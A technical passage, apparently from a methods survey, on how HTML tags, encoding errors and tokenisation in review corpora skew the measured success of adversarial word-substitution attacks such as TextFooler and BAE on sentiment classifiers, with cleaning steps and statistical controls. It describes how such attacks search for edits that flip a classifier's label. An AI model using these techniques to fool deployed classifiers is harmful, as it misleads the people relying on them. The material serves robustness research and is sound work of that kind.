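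The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack flips, so evaluations first run the classifier on the stored reviews and exclude those it gets wrong. An artefact that changes an original prediction therefore changes the denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 clean reviews correctly and an attack flips 460 of them, a success rate of 50%. In a marked-up copy of the same reviews, tags make 60 of the weakest correct predictions wrong before the attack begins. Those 60 are excluded, and the attack flips 400 of the remaining 860, or 47%. The classifier looks more robust on the marked-up copy, although 460 reviews survive the attack in both copies. Tags can also make the classifier look less robust if they narrow the gap between the raw scores without changing the prediction, because the review still counts as correct but is easier to flip.

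The program next selects the words it may edit. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a library that reimplements 16 published attacks. Its rules can protect function words, very short words, or words beyond a certain position in the text. A list of function words might include "don't" but not the treebank's `n't`, so an attack could replace the negation. An HTML tag can instead prevent an edit. A program that splits text at spaces treats `terrible.<br` as one word, finds no synonyms for it, and leaves the reviewer's strongest word unchanged.

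Markup can also use up part of an attack's query limit. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, used a limit of 500 queries per text. An attack such as TextFooler needs about one query per word to rank the words by importance. For an IMDB review of average length, 231 words according to the paper, this takes nearly half the limit. If the program counts each `br` as a word, twelve tags add twelve queries.

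Testers usually report the percentage of words changed, and some attacks limit it. This percentage depends on how the program counts words. The critic's sentence about the "new Conan" has 30, 34 or 36 words when split at spaces, depending on the version. The table shows how this affects an attack that changes three words, and the 20% limit in TextAttack's implementation of an older genetic attack.

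| Version | Words | Three changes as a percentage | Most changes allowed under a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-tokenised | 30 | 10.0% | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34 | 8.8% | 6 |
| Stanford treebank | 36 | 8.3% | 7 |

The attack on the treebank version may make one more change and still report a smaller percentage for the same three edits.

Many attacks check that the new text is close in meaning to the old one before accepting an edit. TextAttack's version of BAE, an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements, compares windows of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts. Splitting one contraction can therefore make a 14-word sentence long enough to be checked. In longer reviews, markup that appears in both versions might raise their similarity score and allow a more drastic substitution.

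The grammar check is the only step where researchers have reported a problem with artefacts in a review corpus. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, to reject edits that introduced errors. They note that the checker has difficulty parsing some Rotten Tomatoes texts because they are already in lower case and split into tokens.

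The artefacts probably had a small effect on the score. Switching off the grammar check raised attack success only from 10.6% to 11.6% on Rotten Tomatoes, from 13.9% to 15.0% on IMDB and from 5.3% to 5.8% on Yelp. If the artefacts made LanguageTool reject acceptable edits, they lowered the Rotten Tomatoes score by about one percentage point at most. They may instead have made it miss real errors, in which case the score should have been lower than 10.6%, but the experiment can't show by how much.

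### Turning tokens back into text

An attack program has to turn its edits into text for the classifier. According to the TextAttack paper, many programs discard the original review after tokenising it, which causes errors in capitalisation and word boundaries. Some replace a piece of a word with a whole word, turning "aren't" into "aren'too". TextAttack avoids this by editing the original text in place.

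When an attack chooses subwords directly, the classifier can also receive different tokens from those the attack selected, because the tokeniser may split the joined text differently. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients to find a probability for every possible token at each position, then draws altered texts from those probabilities. One draw contained `jui` followed by `cy`, which together spell "juicy", but the tokeniser splits that word into `juic` and `y`.

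Guo and colleagues report a token error rate of about 2% from this cause and say that the altered texts still fooled the classifier. They calculated all their accuracies under attack after retokenising, including BERT's 3.0% on IMDB, down from 93.0%. Their check covers damage that the attack introduces, but not tags or mojibake already in the review.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) reports a much larger mismatch, with 31.2% of words splitting differently the second time, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

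Retokenising matters far more when the attack is only an unusual split. Steger and colleagues searched for the most damaging split of each question, and joining the tokens and tokenising the result would have undone the attack completely. Many hosted language models accept only text, so an attacker could not submit the damaging split. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, includes tokenisation filters for this reason.

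### Two corpora with the same robustness

Artefacts can distort a comparison even if every step of the attack works as intended. The figures in this example are invented. An attack succeeds on 60% of marked-up reviews and 40% of clean ones, and these rates are the same in corpus A and corpus B. Among the reviews that the classifier originally labels correctly, 60% contain markup in corpus A but only 10% in corpus B. The overall success rates are

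A: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

B: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%.

The classifier's robustness score is ten points higher on corpus B only because the two corpora contain different proportions of marked-up and clean reviews. Within each type, reviews are equally easy to attack in both corpora. A tester who compares only the totals would wrongly conclude that the classifier is more robust on corpus B.

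With two groups and identical rates within them, the gap between the totals is the difference in markup share multiplied by the difference in success rate. Here that is 0.5 × 20 points, or 10 points. If the markup shares differed by only 5 percentage points, the gap would be 1 point, which most evaluations are too small to detect.

Longer reviews tend to have more tags, so the difference between 60% and 40% in the example could come from length rather than from tags making reviews easier to attack. Testing the same reviews with and without their tags would separate the effect of tags from that of length.

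The mix can also differ between two classifiers tested on one corpus, because they may label different reviews correctly. Suppose the corpus has 500 marked-up and 500 clean reviews, with the same success rates as before. The first classifier labels 450 of each group correctly, and the attack succeeds on 450 of those 900 reviews, or 50%. The second labels 450 clean reviews but only 250 marked-up ones correctly, and the attack succeeds on 330 of those 700, or 47%. The second classifier looks slightly more robust only because it mislabelled half of the marked-up reviews before the attack.

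### When artefacts belong in the test

Whether markup is a confound depends on what the tester wants to know. It is a confound if the tester wants to know whether film reviews are easier to attack than restaurant reviews, and the markup differs only because two teams prepared the files differently. The ten-point gap in the example would then come from how the teams prepared the files rather than from the reviews themselves.

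A company that plans to run its classifier on raw web pages should include artefacts in its test at the rate at which they will occur in use. If 60% of the reviews it expects to classify correctly will contain tags, the right estimate is 52%, and a test on clean reviews alone would give 40%, which is too optimistic. If only 10% will contain tags, the right estimate is 42%, even if the company ran its test on corpus A.

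Some artefacts rarely belong in a robustness test. Hardly any reviewer types `-LRB-` for a bracket, so a classifier's response to that token is weak evidence of how it will perform on new reviews, unless the parser that inserted the token will also process those reviews.

### Stricter rules for valid edits

Changing an evaluation's rules can move the score by far more than the ten points in the example. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning of a review, on a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"). The average was 3.28, well below the 4 that the researchers considered acceptable.

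They then built a stricter version, TFAdjusted, which uses the same search procedure. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum similarity between the original and altered texts at 0.98, and added the grammar check. They chose the similarity thresholds from human ratings. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, not reviews.

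| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 |

The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the fall. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, 74.6% of Yelp reviews and 52.9% of Rotten Tomatoes texts.

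These results show that attack success is very sensitive to which edits count as valid. They aren't evidence about artefacts, because Morris and colleagues changed the rules for valid edits but kept the formatting of the reviews the same.

In the same work, Morris and colleagues did find a confound in earlier comparisons between attacks. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the older genetic attack, but it also had looser rules, so the higher rate did not show that it searched better. When both searches were given the same rules on Rotten Tomatoes, the genetic search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

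A single programming choice can also have a large effect on robustness scores. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a long way in small steps that each pass the similarity check. When they made the program compare with the original and kept the same threshold, its success rate fell from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp and from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News. For Yelp, they used only reviews with fewer than 80 words, about half the average length. Short reviews probably contain fewer escaped line breaks, so this limit also changes the mix of formatting.

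Later researchers still report problems with word substitutions. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study in which 56.5% of attacks changed the sentence's meaning, and uses character edits instead.

### Which successes should count

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter success rate in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. An attack counts only if it fools the classifier, leaves the correct label unchanged, and gets past a detector trained to recognise altered texts. They tested five attacks on 19 models, using 100 news items from AG News and 100 sentence pairs from MNLI. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10–20%.

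The score of DeepWordBug, which edits characters, fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 on AG News under the new measure. TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) fell from 94.9% to 6% on MNLI. By GPT-4's judgement, three of the five attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of the MNLI examples.

The two added conditions deserve different weight. If an edit changes the correct label, the classifier may have been right to change its prediction, and the original success rate was too high. If a detector catches the edit, the classifier has still failed, and a system without a detector would have no protection against it. The detector was also trained on TextFooler's edits, so the drop for TextFooler is less surprising.

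Asthana and colleagues had five workers rate the sentiment of each altered text. By median rating, only 52.4% of the successful attacks on IMDB and 50.7% on SST-2 kept the original label. A neutral median counted as a change, so some of the rest had only become unclear. Even so, a large share of the reported success on these corpora may come from edits that changed what the review said.

Artefacts can also affect the score through a detector. Suppose the attack program converts every review it edits to lower case. A detector trained on original and altered reviews could then tell them apart by their capitals rather than by the substituted words. The stricter success rate would fall, but an attacker could restore it by putting the capitals back.

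### Comparing corpora with different formatting

A difference in robustness scores between corpora can have many explanations, as the IMDB and SST-2 results in *TCAB* show. TextFooler succeeded on 51% of IMDB reviews and 94% of SST-2 texts, averaged over three models. Asthana and colleagues say they used the texts without any cleaning. Their count of 68,221 SST-2 texts exactly matches the combined training and development sets in the *GLUE* version, so those texts were almost certainly lowercase and already tokenized. Their IMDB reviews probably still had `<br />` tags.

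Formatting could therefore explain part of the 43-point gap, but the query limit more likely explains most of it, because most of the gap disappears when long reviews get enough queries. On IMDB, Jin and colleagues' original TextFooler attack used an average of 1,134 queries, more than twice the number *TCAB* allowed, and succeeded on 85% of reviews. Morris and colleagues measured almost the same success rate, 86.6%, on Rotten Tomatoes, whose texts are as short as those in SST-2.

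The choice of software also affects how often an attack succeeds. *TCAB* includes two implementations of TextBugger, an attack that mixes character and word edits, from the libraries TextAttack and OpenAttack. On IMDB, TextAttack's version succeeded 57% of the time and OpenAttack's 79%. On SST-2 the order reversed, with 68% for TextAttack and 65% for OpenAttack. The two versions didn't attack the same number of texts, so the samples may account for some of the difference.

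Results can differ even when the attack and the corpus have the same names. In the TextAttack paper, TextFooler fooled BERT on every IMDB review it attacked from a sample of 100, compared with 85% in the original TextFooler paper. Differences in the classifier, the sample and the copy of IMDB could each have contributed, and the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

Tests that train a classifier on one corpus and measure its accuracy on another have the same weakness. But if accuracy hardly falls between two corpora with different formatting, the formatting is probably doing little harm, unless some other difference makes the second corpus easier. Gupta and colleagues found 14 pairs of training and test sets, across several tasks, where at least one model scored above 90% on its own corpus and lost no more than 3 points on the other. They conclude that sentiment classification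 offers limited room for improvement on such tests. Even so, a classifier could be equally accurate on unaltered text from both corpora and still be easier to attack on one of them.

### Attack evaluations from 2025 and 2026

No attack evaluation from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of preprocessing artefacts on a review corpus. The nearest work covers other kinds of text.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) has the most relevant design. It trains detectors of AI-generated text on raw or normalised text, then tests them on raw or normalised text, with and without attacks. In six of the eight combinations, attacks lowered the score by less than 3.4 points. In the other two, where the detectors were trained on normalised text and tested on raw text, attacks lowered it by 12.79 and 15.80 points.

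A mismatch in preprocessing can therefore make a model look much easier to attack. But the raw training text included attacked passages, so normalising it also removed attacks that the detector could have learned from. Removing `<br />` tags from IMDB's training reviews would not remove any attacks, so the effect could be much smaller.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests preprocessing as a defence. This can show whether cleaning repairs an attacked email, but not whether artefacts in the stored emails had already biased the score. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a white-space token that testers of Llama 2 have to insert by hand because the tokeniser omits it even with the correct template.

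*DecisionRobust* (2026) adds two baselines to an attack evaluation. The first sends each unchanged request to the model eight times to measure how often the answer changes by chance, and the second tries four ordinary paraphrases. In all 16 groups of texts, the combined attacks caused more failures than repetition did. They also caused more failures than paraphrasing once edits that changed the correct label were excluded. These baselines separate the attack's effect from chance and from ordinary rewording, but neither measures the effect of a change in formatting alone.

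## Cleaning the text without changing the task

A tester who finds artefacts in a review corpus can repair the text or normalise it. A repair restores the characters the reviewer submitted, for example by turning `fiancÃ©` back into "fiancé". Normalisation makes texts more alike by changing what reviewers wrote, for example by putting every word in lower case. Researchers call both processes cleaning, but normalisation can remove words or marks that express the reviewer's opinion.

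### A conservative sequence

Each step below reverses one known kind of damage and leaves the rest of the text alone.

1. Look for the original release, because no rule can restore letters or capitals that a later copy has lost.
2. Repair wrongly decoded characters.
3. Undo the escapes that the file format added, such as a backslash before a quotation mark.
4. Decode HTML codes such as `&lt;`, which stands for a "less than" sign.
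5. Replace each line-break tag with a line break.
6. Restore ordinary spacing around punctuation and inside contractions.
7. Pass the result to the model's own tokeniser.

The review in this example is invented and has more kinds of damage than one corpus is likely to contain. It has no original release, so step 1 changes nothing.

```
Stored text
Laughs &lt; yawns.<br /><br />My fiancÃ© said \"skip it\" , and I ca n't disagree.

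After step 2 (decoding)
Laughs &lt; yawns.<br /><br />My fiancé said \"skip it\" , and I ca n't disagree.

After step 3 (escapes)
Laughs &lt; yawns.<br /><br />My fiancé said "skip it" , and I ca n't disagree.

After step 4 (HTML codes)
Laughs < yawns.<br /><br />My fiancé said "skip it" , and I ca n't disagree.

After step 5 (line breaks)
Laughs < yawns.

My fiancé said "skip it" , and I ca n't disagree.

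After step 6 (spacing)
Laughs < yawns.

My fiancé said "skip it", and I can't disagree.

After step 7 (units before any split into subwords)
laughs | < | yawns | . | my | fiance | said | " | skip | it | " | , |
and | i | can | ' | t | disagree | .
```

The last version follows the rules of lower-case BERT. That model's tokeniser removes capitals, accents and line breaks itself, so the tester doesn't need to remove them beforehand, and another model may be able to use them.

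An official release can also contain errors, so the latest version may be better than the first. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard form for documenting datasets, uses the film reviews that Pang and colleagues collected as an example. A script that removed standard website text from these reviews sometimes deleted too much of the review, and the dataset's makers fixed this in a later version. The form also has a place for a link to the raw data.

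Decoding comes early because other steps can destroy the characters it needs. For example, a UTF-8 "à" misread as Latin-1 becomes "Ã" and a non-breaking space. If a script then replaces every unusual space with an ordinary one, or lowercases "Ã" to "ã", the characters no longer match the original bytes and the usual repair fails.

Undoing escapes before looking for tags also prevents missed tags. Some programs that write JSON put a backslash before every slash, so a rule for `<br />` would not match `<br \/>`.

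Decoding the codes (step 4) before removing tags (step 5) reveals tags that an earlier program had stored as `&lt;br /&gt;`, but it also turns the reviewer's "less than" sign into a character that could begin a tag. Step 5 must therefore match only line-break tags. A tester who wants to remove all HTML tags should run an HTML parser before decoding.

The tester should generally undo the most recent damage first. This sequence is for text that came from a web page, was saved to a file with escapes, and was then read with the wrong encoding. A corpus with a different history may need a different order. For example, if a tokeniser has already split a tag into `< br / >`, the tester has to rejoin it before step 5.

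Each decoder should normally run only once. The first pass turns `&amp;lt;` into `&lt;`, which may be what the reviewer of an HTML manual typed. A second pass would change it to `<`.

### Rules that damage the review

Deleting a line-break tag without replacing it can join two words. The IMDB review that begins `Pros: Nothing<br /><br />Cons: Everything` would become `Pros: NothingCons: Everything`. BERT's tokeniser would treat "NothingCons" as one unfamiliar word and split it into pieces.

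A rule that deletes everything from `<` to the next `>` does more damage. In the example after step 4, it removes `< yawns.<br />` as if it were one tag, then removes the second tag. The review now begins "Laughs My fiancé said", so a complaint about yawning has become a mention of laughter. The same rule can delete the text after a typed heart, `<3`. Reviewers probably use hearts more often in praise, so the rule probably damages more positive reviews than negative ones.

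The order of steps can also make a decoder useless. *CPC-CMS* (2025), which compares methods of classifying sentiment, lists the optional removal of non-alphabetic characters before HTML decoding. Removing those characters turns `&lt;` into `lt`, which a decoder can't convert to `<`. The paper's example document contains no HTML, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

### Why normalisation changes the task

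If a copy of the submitted review survives, a tester can use it to find errors in a repair. The same comparison cannot show whether normalisation is correct, because normalisation changes text even when nothing is damaged.

Descriptions of cleaning often mix repairs with changes to what reviewers wrote. *An empirical investigation into the properties of standard word embeddings* (2026) removes both HTML tags and punctuation from IMDB and calls the combined step normalisation. Removing the tags can be a repair if the breaks between words survive, but removing the punctuation changes what the reviewers typed. The paper gives misspelt and incomplete words as the reason for cleaning, though neither operation corrects them.

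*The Text Classification Pipeline* (Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia, 2024) gives examples of how much normalisation can change a text. Removing numbers turns "gr8" into "gr". One way of handling negation replaces "not happy" with "sad", which may be stronger than what the writer meant. Stemming reduces words to a common root, so "different" becomes "differ".

Removing stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "is", can reverse an opinion if the stop-word list includes "not". For example, "The film is not boring" becomes "film boring". Siino and colleagues therefore recommend handling negation before removing stop words. Keeping "no" and "not" is not enough if the list also contains contractions such as "isn't".

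Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form. *Exploring Efficient Learning of Small BERT Networks with LoRA and DoRA* (2025) gives the example of "best" becoming "good". This may not matter when labels are only positive and negative, but it removes information a classifier could use to tell a five-star review from a four-star one.

### De-tokenisers

Step 6 is difficult for a corpus such as the Stanford treebank, where almost every sentence has extra spaces. A de-tokeniser f is invertible if a second program g can recover the exact stored text from its output, so that g(f(x)) = x for every text x in the corpus.

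In 2019, OpenAI used invertible de-tokenisers to test its language model GPT-2 on older corpora. It had trained the model on ordinary web pages, but the test texts contained separated punctuation, split contractions and the marker `<UNK>` in place of rare words. That marker occurred only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of training text.

OpenAI measured performance on several of these corpora by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

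perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × log p(text)),

where p(text) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text and N is the number of units in the original version, usually words. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Because the de-tokenisers were invertible, OpenAI could calculate the probability of the restored text and still divide by the original N. A lossy conversion could have lowered the perplexity by deleting the words that were hardest to predict.

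De-tokenising improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5. For comparison, doubling the model from 762 million to 1,542 million parameters improved it by 1.6 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and by 4.6 on the Penn Treebank.

These gains show that formatting strongly affects how well a model predicts text, but they don't measure a classifier's robustness. Perplexity counts every token, so a model can improve just by predicting commas and contractions better. A sentiment classifier produces one label for the whole review, and that label may stay the same when the formatting changes. OpenAI also tested GPT-2 without further training on these corpora, but for a classifier trained on the treebank, de-tokenising only the test reviews could create a mismatch with the training data.

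A de-tokeniser written for one corpus can damage another. Stanford NLP distributes one for WikiText with about two dozen search-and-replace rules. Most are harmless, such as the rule that turns `@-@` with a space on each side into a hyphen. But another replaces a standalone capital N with 1, so "Guns N Roses" in a music review would become "Guns 1 Roses". This rule also means that the original text cannot always be recovered, because a 1 in the output could have been either a 1 or an N.

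Two other rules together change `it was ' great ' fun` to `it was'great' fun`. The program mistakes the opening quotation mark after "was" for a plural possessive apostrophe and removes the space before it. It also leaves the space before a final full stop if no space follows the full stop.

A tester can find some of these errors by splitting the restored text again with the corpus's original tokeniser and comparing the result with the stored version. A perfect match shows that no information was lost, but the restored text may still not look like ordinary writing. For example, replacing every space with an underscore would also be reversible.

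### Evidence on cleaning and accuracy

Most experiments on cleaning change several things at once. For example, Zekaoui, Yousfi and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the Evolution of Advanced Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained BERT on IMDB with and without what they call exhaustive cleaning. They stemmed and lemmatised the words and removed punctuation, URLs and all stop words except "no", "nor" and "not". With cleaning, F1 fell from 94.1% to 92.1% and accuracy from 94.0% to 92.2%.

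The length limit is unlikely to explain the loss. The classifier accepted up to 384 tokens, and removing words lets more of a long review fit, which should have improved the score. Zekaoui and colleagues suggest that BERT needs the deleted words for context. This is plausible, but they report only one result for each setting, and they applied the cleaning operations together, so we can't tell which one lowered the score.

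The result is also weak evidence against removing `<br />` tags. Zekaoui and colleagues describe IMDB as already cleaned, although the usual copies contain these tags. They don't list tag removal as a separate step, and if their script deleted only the punctuation, it left the letters "br" in the reviews.

Pa and Kazemi (2022), in *DL based analysis of movie reviews*, report a much larger effect. When they removed HTML tags and URLs from IMDB, validation accuracy fell to 50%, chance level. Removing tags leaves words such as "awful" and "wonderful" in place, so the drop is more likely due to a training failure or a programming error than to the loss of useful markup.

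Their description of the steps supports this. Pa and Kazemi say they first removed every character except letters and digits. If they did, no complete tags remained for a later step to remove, and both runs should have received nearly the same text. They also say they replaced white space with "no space". Doing this to a whole review would turn it into one long string that could not be in their 1,000-word vocabulary, but it would also have ruined the run that kept the tags.

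Their best reported result, 99.2% validation accuracy for an LSTM, is also hard to explain, because the best of the 15 pretrained models that Zekaoui and colleagues tested reached 95.6%.

The work on small BERT networks found no significant differences between several cleaning pipelines that removed stop words and punctuation, lemmatised words and expanded contractions. Together with Zekaoui and colleagues' result, this suggests that heavy normalisation helps BERT little and may do some harm.

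### Adding or changing one step at a time

In *Empirical Evaluation of Preprocessing and Balancing Techniques Impact Across Algorithm-Vectorizer Combinations*, Motta, Souza and colleagues cleaned 14,224 reviews from Steam, an online games shop, adding one step at a time. About 84% were positive. The first step replaced HTML tags, normalised HTML codes and removed line breaks. In the table, recall is the share of reviews with a given label that the classifier identified correctly.

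| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall, negative | Recall, positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.59 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.53 |
| VADER | 0.73 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.48 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Random forest | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Support vector classifier | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

TextBlob and VADER add up fixed sentiment scores for words, while the other two models learn from weighted word counts. The random forest's accuracy hardly changed, but its recall on negative reviews nearly doubled from a very low level. TextBlob switched many reviews, both positive and negative, to the negative label.

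This first step probably removed more than markup. The next three steps, which removed emojis, numbers and punctuation, changed none of the results. Motta and colleagues conclude that the reviews contained very few of these characters, but it would be surprising if more than 14,000 game reviews had almost no punctuation. They also describe the first step as removing special characters, so it may have already deleted the punctuation and emojis.

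Motta and colleagues counted a TextBlob score of zero as negative, so deleting a smiling emoticon could change a short positive review's label, which could explain TextBlob's results. Their experiment added preprocessing steps in sequence but probably didn't isolate the effect of removing HTML.

Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2026), in *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis*, tested 5,120 combinations of preprocessing steps in 15 orders on three sets of tweets. With a support vector machine, the best order's average F1 score was at most 0.42 percentage points higher than the worst's. The choice of tokeniser had the largest effect and spelling correction the smallest. Lower-casing was the only cleaning operation with a consistent, large benefit, which makes sense for classifiers that count words, because they otherwise treat "Great" and "great" as unrelated.

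Magsarjav and colleagues advise keeping negation words, but they didn't test that advice, because they only compared removing stop words with keeping them. Their finding that order has a small effect also doesn't apply to the sequence above, because they reordered normalisation steps and didn't include HTML decoding or mojibake repair, where the wrong order can make a repair impossible.

Budianoor, Saputro and colleagues come closest to a single-step test with a modern model in *Quantifying the Impact of Text Preprocessing on IndoBERT Fine-Tuning*. They compared six preprocessing versions on 3,500 Indonesian Instagram comments about food. Replacing slang with standard words raised macro F1, the average F1 score across the three labels, by 6.1 points over no preprocessing.

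The test set had only 350 comments, about 51 of them negative, so each negative comment the model missed reduced recall for that label by about two points. Replacing slang is also normalisation, because the commenters chose those words. The result shows that a pretrained model can benefit from a change in wording, but Budianoor and colleagues didn't test removing HTML tags or repairing encoding errors.

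None of these experiments isolates the effect of repairing preprocessing artefacts on a BERT classifier's accuracy. They also measure performance only on ordinary text, so they can't show whether cleaning changes an attack's success rate.

### Checking labels and classes

Before using cleaned reviews, a tester should save the raw text under the same identifiers and record which rules changed each review. A program can then compare the number of negation words in each review before and after cleaning, counting `ca n't` and "can't" as the same word. Cleaning should almost never change this number, so the tester should read any review where it does.

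Readers should also compare the raw and cleaned versions of a random sample of changed reviews and note any edit that affects the opinion. If they find none in 300 reviews, such edits probably occur in fewer than 1% of all changed reviews, at the 95% confidence level. Sampling each rule separately keeps a rare, damaging rule from being missed among the edits made by a common, harmless one.

The tester should count the changed reviews, deleted words and reviews left empty separately for each label. *Benchmarking Logistic Regression, SVM, Naive Bayes, and IndoBERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a pipeline for Indonesian product reviews that removes punctuation and emojis, then discards any review with no text left. A review consisting only of a thumbs-up emoji would be discarded, even though its opinion is clear.

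Suppose a corpus has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews, and removing emojis leaves 150 positive and 30 negative reviews empty. The total loss is 1.8%, but the corpus loses 3% of its positive reviews and 0.6% of its negative ones. Keeping the emojis would avoid this imbalance. If a review is empty for another reason, the tester should exclude it from both the raw and cleaned versions and report how many reviews of each label were lost.

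Rules that extract labels also need checking. In the film-review corpus described in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a script found star ratings in the text, used them as labels and deleted them. It sometimes missed half stars, which affected the labels of negative reviews. It also failed to delete repeated ratings, so some reviews still contained their ratings until a later version removed them.

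## Experimental controls that isolate the effect of artefacts

Comparing a classifier's predictions on the raw and repaired versions of each review holds everything but the text fixed, but it does not show why a prediction changed. A repair may flip a prediction because it removes the artefact, because any edit would have done so, or because the classifier was trained on only one of the two formats. The design below adds a control for each possibility. Researchers have used parts of it on other tasks, but no one appears to have run all of it on a review corpus.

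### Raw and repaired text in a frozen model

In the simplest comparison, the tester runs a frozen model, whose weights don't change, on both versions of each review and counts the results. This invented example uses a two-label classifier and a corpus of 1,000 reviews.

| | Repaired version right | Repaired version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw version right** | 899 | 6 |
| **Raw version wrong** | 12 | 83 |

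This repair flips 18 predictions, an instability of 1.8%. It corrects 12 predictions and introduces 6 errors, so accuracy rises from 90.5% to 91.1%.

McNemar's test checks whether a split of 12 to 6 is more lopsided than chance would easily produce. It ignores the other 982 reviews, because they tell us nothing about a difference between the versions. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the number of breaks would behave like the number of heads in 18 coin tosses. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore

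p = 2 × [C(18,0) + C(18,1) + … + C(18,6)] / 2¹⁸ = 2 × 31,180 / 262,144 ≈ 0.24,

where C(18,k) is the number of ways to get k heads. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares language models on Yiddish, runs the same calculation with a standard function in the Python library SciPy.

The 1.8% flip rate measures how often this repair changed the label, but not whether the changes were improvements or whether the artefacts caused them. It also depends on how many reviews contained artefacts. If only 200 of the 1,000 reviews did, the other 800 are identical in both versions, and the flip rate among affected reviews is 9%.

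The 0.6 points are a net figure. A repair with 300 fixes and 294 breaks would give the same gain with far more instability.

The p-value concerns only the direction of the flips. With 9 fixes and 9 breaks it would be 1, although 18 predictions would still have changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +1.4 points, so the data are consistent with a slight loss as well as a useful gain, and the p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that the repair has no effect on accuracy.

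Fewer flips can give stronger evidence if they are more one-sided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 8 fixes and 1 break among 20 cases, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

The exact test is also conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference and at most 100 pairs. At a 5% threshold, the rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In the example, mid-p is 0.238 − 0.071, or about 0.17, so the conclusion stays the same.

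A larger sample would help more than a different test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimated that the 1,821 test sentences in SST-2 were enough to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a gain of about one point over the best model of the time. The required number depends on the size of the difference and on how often the two sets of predictions agree. A tester who expects 1.2% fixes and 0.6% breaks needs about 3,900 reviews. IMDB's test set is large enough for that, but SST-2's is not. Card and colleagues warn that a small experiment that does reach significance will probably exaggerate the effect.

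The sample must include reviews that the model labels correctly, because only a correct prediction can become wrong after a repair (a break). If the tester repaired only the 95 reviews the model got wrong, the result would be 12 fixes and no breaks, with a p-value of 0.0005.

### Placebo edits

Some predictions flip after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrase control, the first result would look like gender bias.

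An artefact repair needs a similar placebo, a harmless edit of about the same size in about the same place. Size matters because larger edits cause more flips. Yang and colleagues found that, on one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase increased from 5% to 60%. A repair that changes 3% of the tokens would look harmless compared with a paraphrase that changes 20%.

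The right placebo depends on the artefact. To repair a garbled word, a tester changes `clichÃ©s` to `clichés`. The placebo leaves the garbled word unchanged and alters an intact word nearby, such as "film" to "movie". For tags, the repair replaces each `<br />` with a line break, and the placebo replaces it with `----`, which takes up four BERT tokens, as the tag does. If the placebo version gets the same prediction as the raw review, the space the tag occupies probably matters more than the tag itself. Hyphens may have an effect of their own, so trying several fillers is worthwhile.

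Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, tested language models that answer questions from retrieved passages, using placebo edits matched for length and position. For questions that a model had answered wrongly, one edit added missing passages to the prompt, and its placebo added the same number of irrelevant passages. The missing passages corrected 22.3 percentage points more of the answers than the placebo did, so the longer prompt alone can't explain the improvement.

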